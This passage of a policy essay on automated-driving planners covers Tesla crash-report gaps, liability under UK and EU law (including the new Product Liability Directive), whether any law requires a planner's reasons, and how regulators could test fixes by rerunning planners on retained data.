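Two earlier crashes show how much can depend on the missing description. In October 2025, one Tesla stopped on a motorway in Arizona and another on one in Florida. Other vehicles hit them, and a driver died in each case. The systems may have braked for obstacles that weren't there, which would be a fault in the planner. But TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* points out that the drivers may instead have fallen ill or asleep, and the cars may have stopped because they got no response. That would be a safety feature working as intended, though in a dangerous place. The public records list only a speed of zero and an engaged system, so they don't show which explanation is right.

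A company has some reason to keep these details private. A rival could compare crashes across software versions to estimate how fast the system is improving, or learn from the descriptions which situations it handles badly. This is a fair argument for withholding technical detail but a much weaker one for withholding the product's name, because a competitor gains little from knowing whether Autopilot or FSD was on. Other large manufacturers also publish their descriptions without apparent harm.

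Counts of crash reports don't show whether Tesla's crash rate per mile is rising or falling. UA.News, citing Electrek, gives 264 reports for September 2026, the highest monthly total so far, and 69 fatal crashes among 4,669 reports since 2019. But the fleet has also grown, and Tesla doesn't publish mileage that outsiders can audit, so nobody outside the company can calculate the rate.

### Deciding who pays

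The driver of the oncoming car may not need to know why the planner sent the automated car into the intersection. A recording that shows the car entering on red could be enough for her claim. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 goes further for injured people by making the insurer pay first when an insured car causes a crash while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. An injured driver mainly needs evidence that the car was driving itself and caused the crash.

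The reason matters more when the insurer tries to recover the money. If the planner applied the green arrow to the wrong lane because of a faulty map, the map's supplier may share the liability. If the planner had learned to follow the car alongside, its developer is the more likely target. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work that describes a "responsibility gap", when it is unclear whether the system or a human caused an accident, and a "liability gap" over who must compensate the injured. Approving a planner separately from the car could widen both gaps. A UK paper on that option, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, warns that suppliers and car makers might withhold information from each other and legal responsibility could be unclear.

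In a Level 2 car, the court would also have to consider the driver. Under UN rules for driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, the driver remains fully responsible for controlling the car while using the system. A log of warnings, steering and braking is therefore more useful than an explanation of the planner's decisions, because it can show whether the driver had time to intervene.

The EU has partly solved the problem of proving a defect by shifting the burden of proof to the manufacturer in some cases. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and to present it in a form that is easy to understand. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume the defect once the injured person shows that it is likely. The manufacturer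 can rebut this presumption, which gives an advantage to companies that can explain their planners.

### Does any law require the planner's reasons?

Atakishiyev and colleagues make a better case that the law should require driving systems to explain their decisions than that it already does. They argue that systems need to give explanations to comply with regulations in many jurisdictions, and cite the EU's data protection law and its guidelines on trustworthy AI. But the guidelines are voluntary, and the data protection law is aimed at automated decisions about individuals, such as refusing someone a loan. It probably doesn't cover a car's decision to enter a junction.

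The EU's AI Act adds little to these requirements for now. Its duties for high-risk systems include keeping logs and making outputs interpretable, but most don't apply directly to cars. The Commission must instead take them into account when it writes new vehicle-approval rules. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but only for listed uses such as hiring and credit, not for a car's planner.

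Some other rules require people to give explanations, but not of why a planner chose its trajectory. A manufacturer has to justify its safety case, British authorities can make companies answer questions, and NHTSA's crash reports include a written account of what happened. One UN proposal, from Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the ETSC, would require the car itself to give an explanation, but only of why it had called off a handover of control, and only to the user.

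### Are results enough?

Many people would say that regulators should judge a driving system by what it does and not require reasons for its decisions. A driving examiner passes a learner for driving well and doesn't ask how her brain recognises a red light. Afterwards, her record of crashes and offences determines whether she keeps her licence. The UN group that will revise the new regulations has instructions to keep them performance-based and technology-neutral, which favours this approach. Requiring reasons might also make things worse, because a company could comply by adding a captioner whose text has no effect on the driving.

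A large fleet can also test a fix quickly. Suppose 3,000 cars each meet 100 red lights a day and run one in every 200,000, which is three violations every two days across the fleet. If the company installs a fix and the fleet then goes two days, or 600,000 red lights, without a violation, the authority can be 95% confident that the rate has fallen.

Regulators can look for warning signs as well as violations. In European Commission research summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.88 on a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. But measures like this detect danger after it has begun to develop, and the distance to the vehicle ahead would not flag a car that runs a red light at an empty junction.

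The overall rate fell over the two clean days, but the cause may remain. If the planner fails only when the sun is low behind the signals, two cloudy days would not test the fix. A fix can also remove the most common cause and leave another. If eight of every ten violations came from responding to the wrong lane's signal and two from following the car alongside, correcting the first would reduce violations by 80% and look like a success. Something similar may have happened with Waymo's school-bus recall, since violations continued after the update.

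The comparison with human drivers also fails here. Unlike one careless driver's habits, a software fault may affect every car that runs the same software. A planner's failure is also harder to explain in a way that investigators can check. If a driver tells the police that the sun was in her eyes, her account may be false, but they can check it against the time of day and what other people know about low sun. Investigators have far less experience of how neural networks fail to check an explanation against.

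An authority therefore needs to know the cause, but that doesn't mean the law should demand a written reason. If the law required the company to keep the sensor data and the exact planner, and to let independent investigators rerun the planner on the data after changing either one, they could test the company's explanation. After the fix, they could repeat the same changes with the new planner in glare, beside green arrows and next to moving cars, without waiting for the right weather. These tests would still miss causes that nobody thought to check.

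Such a duty would be especially useful if regulators adopt a proposal that the Netherlands made in October 2026. Under it, regulators would audit how a company manages its data, training, testing and changes, instead of approving the model again after each update. That would suit companies that retrain often, but a well-run process can still produce a planner that follows the car beside it through a red light. The UN group has put end-to-end systems on its list of work, but its draft amendments aren't due until January 2029, and developers will probably have retrained their planners many times by then.
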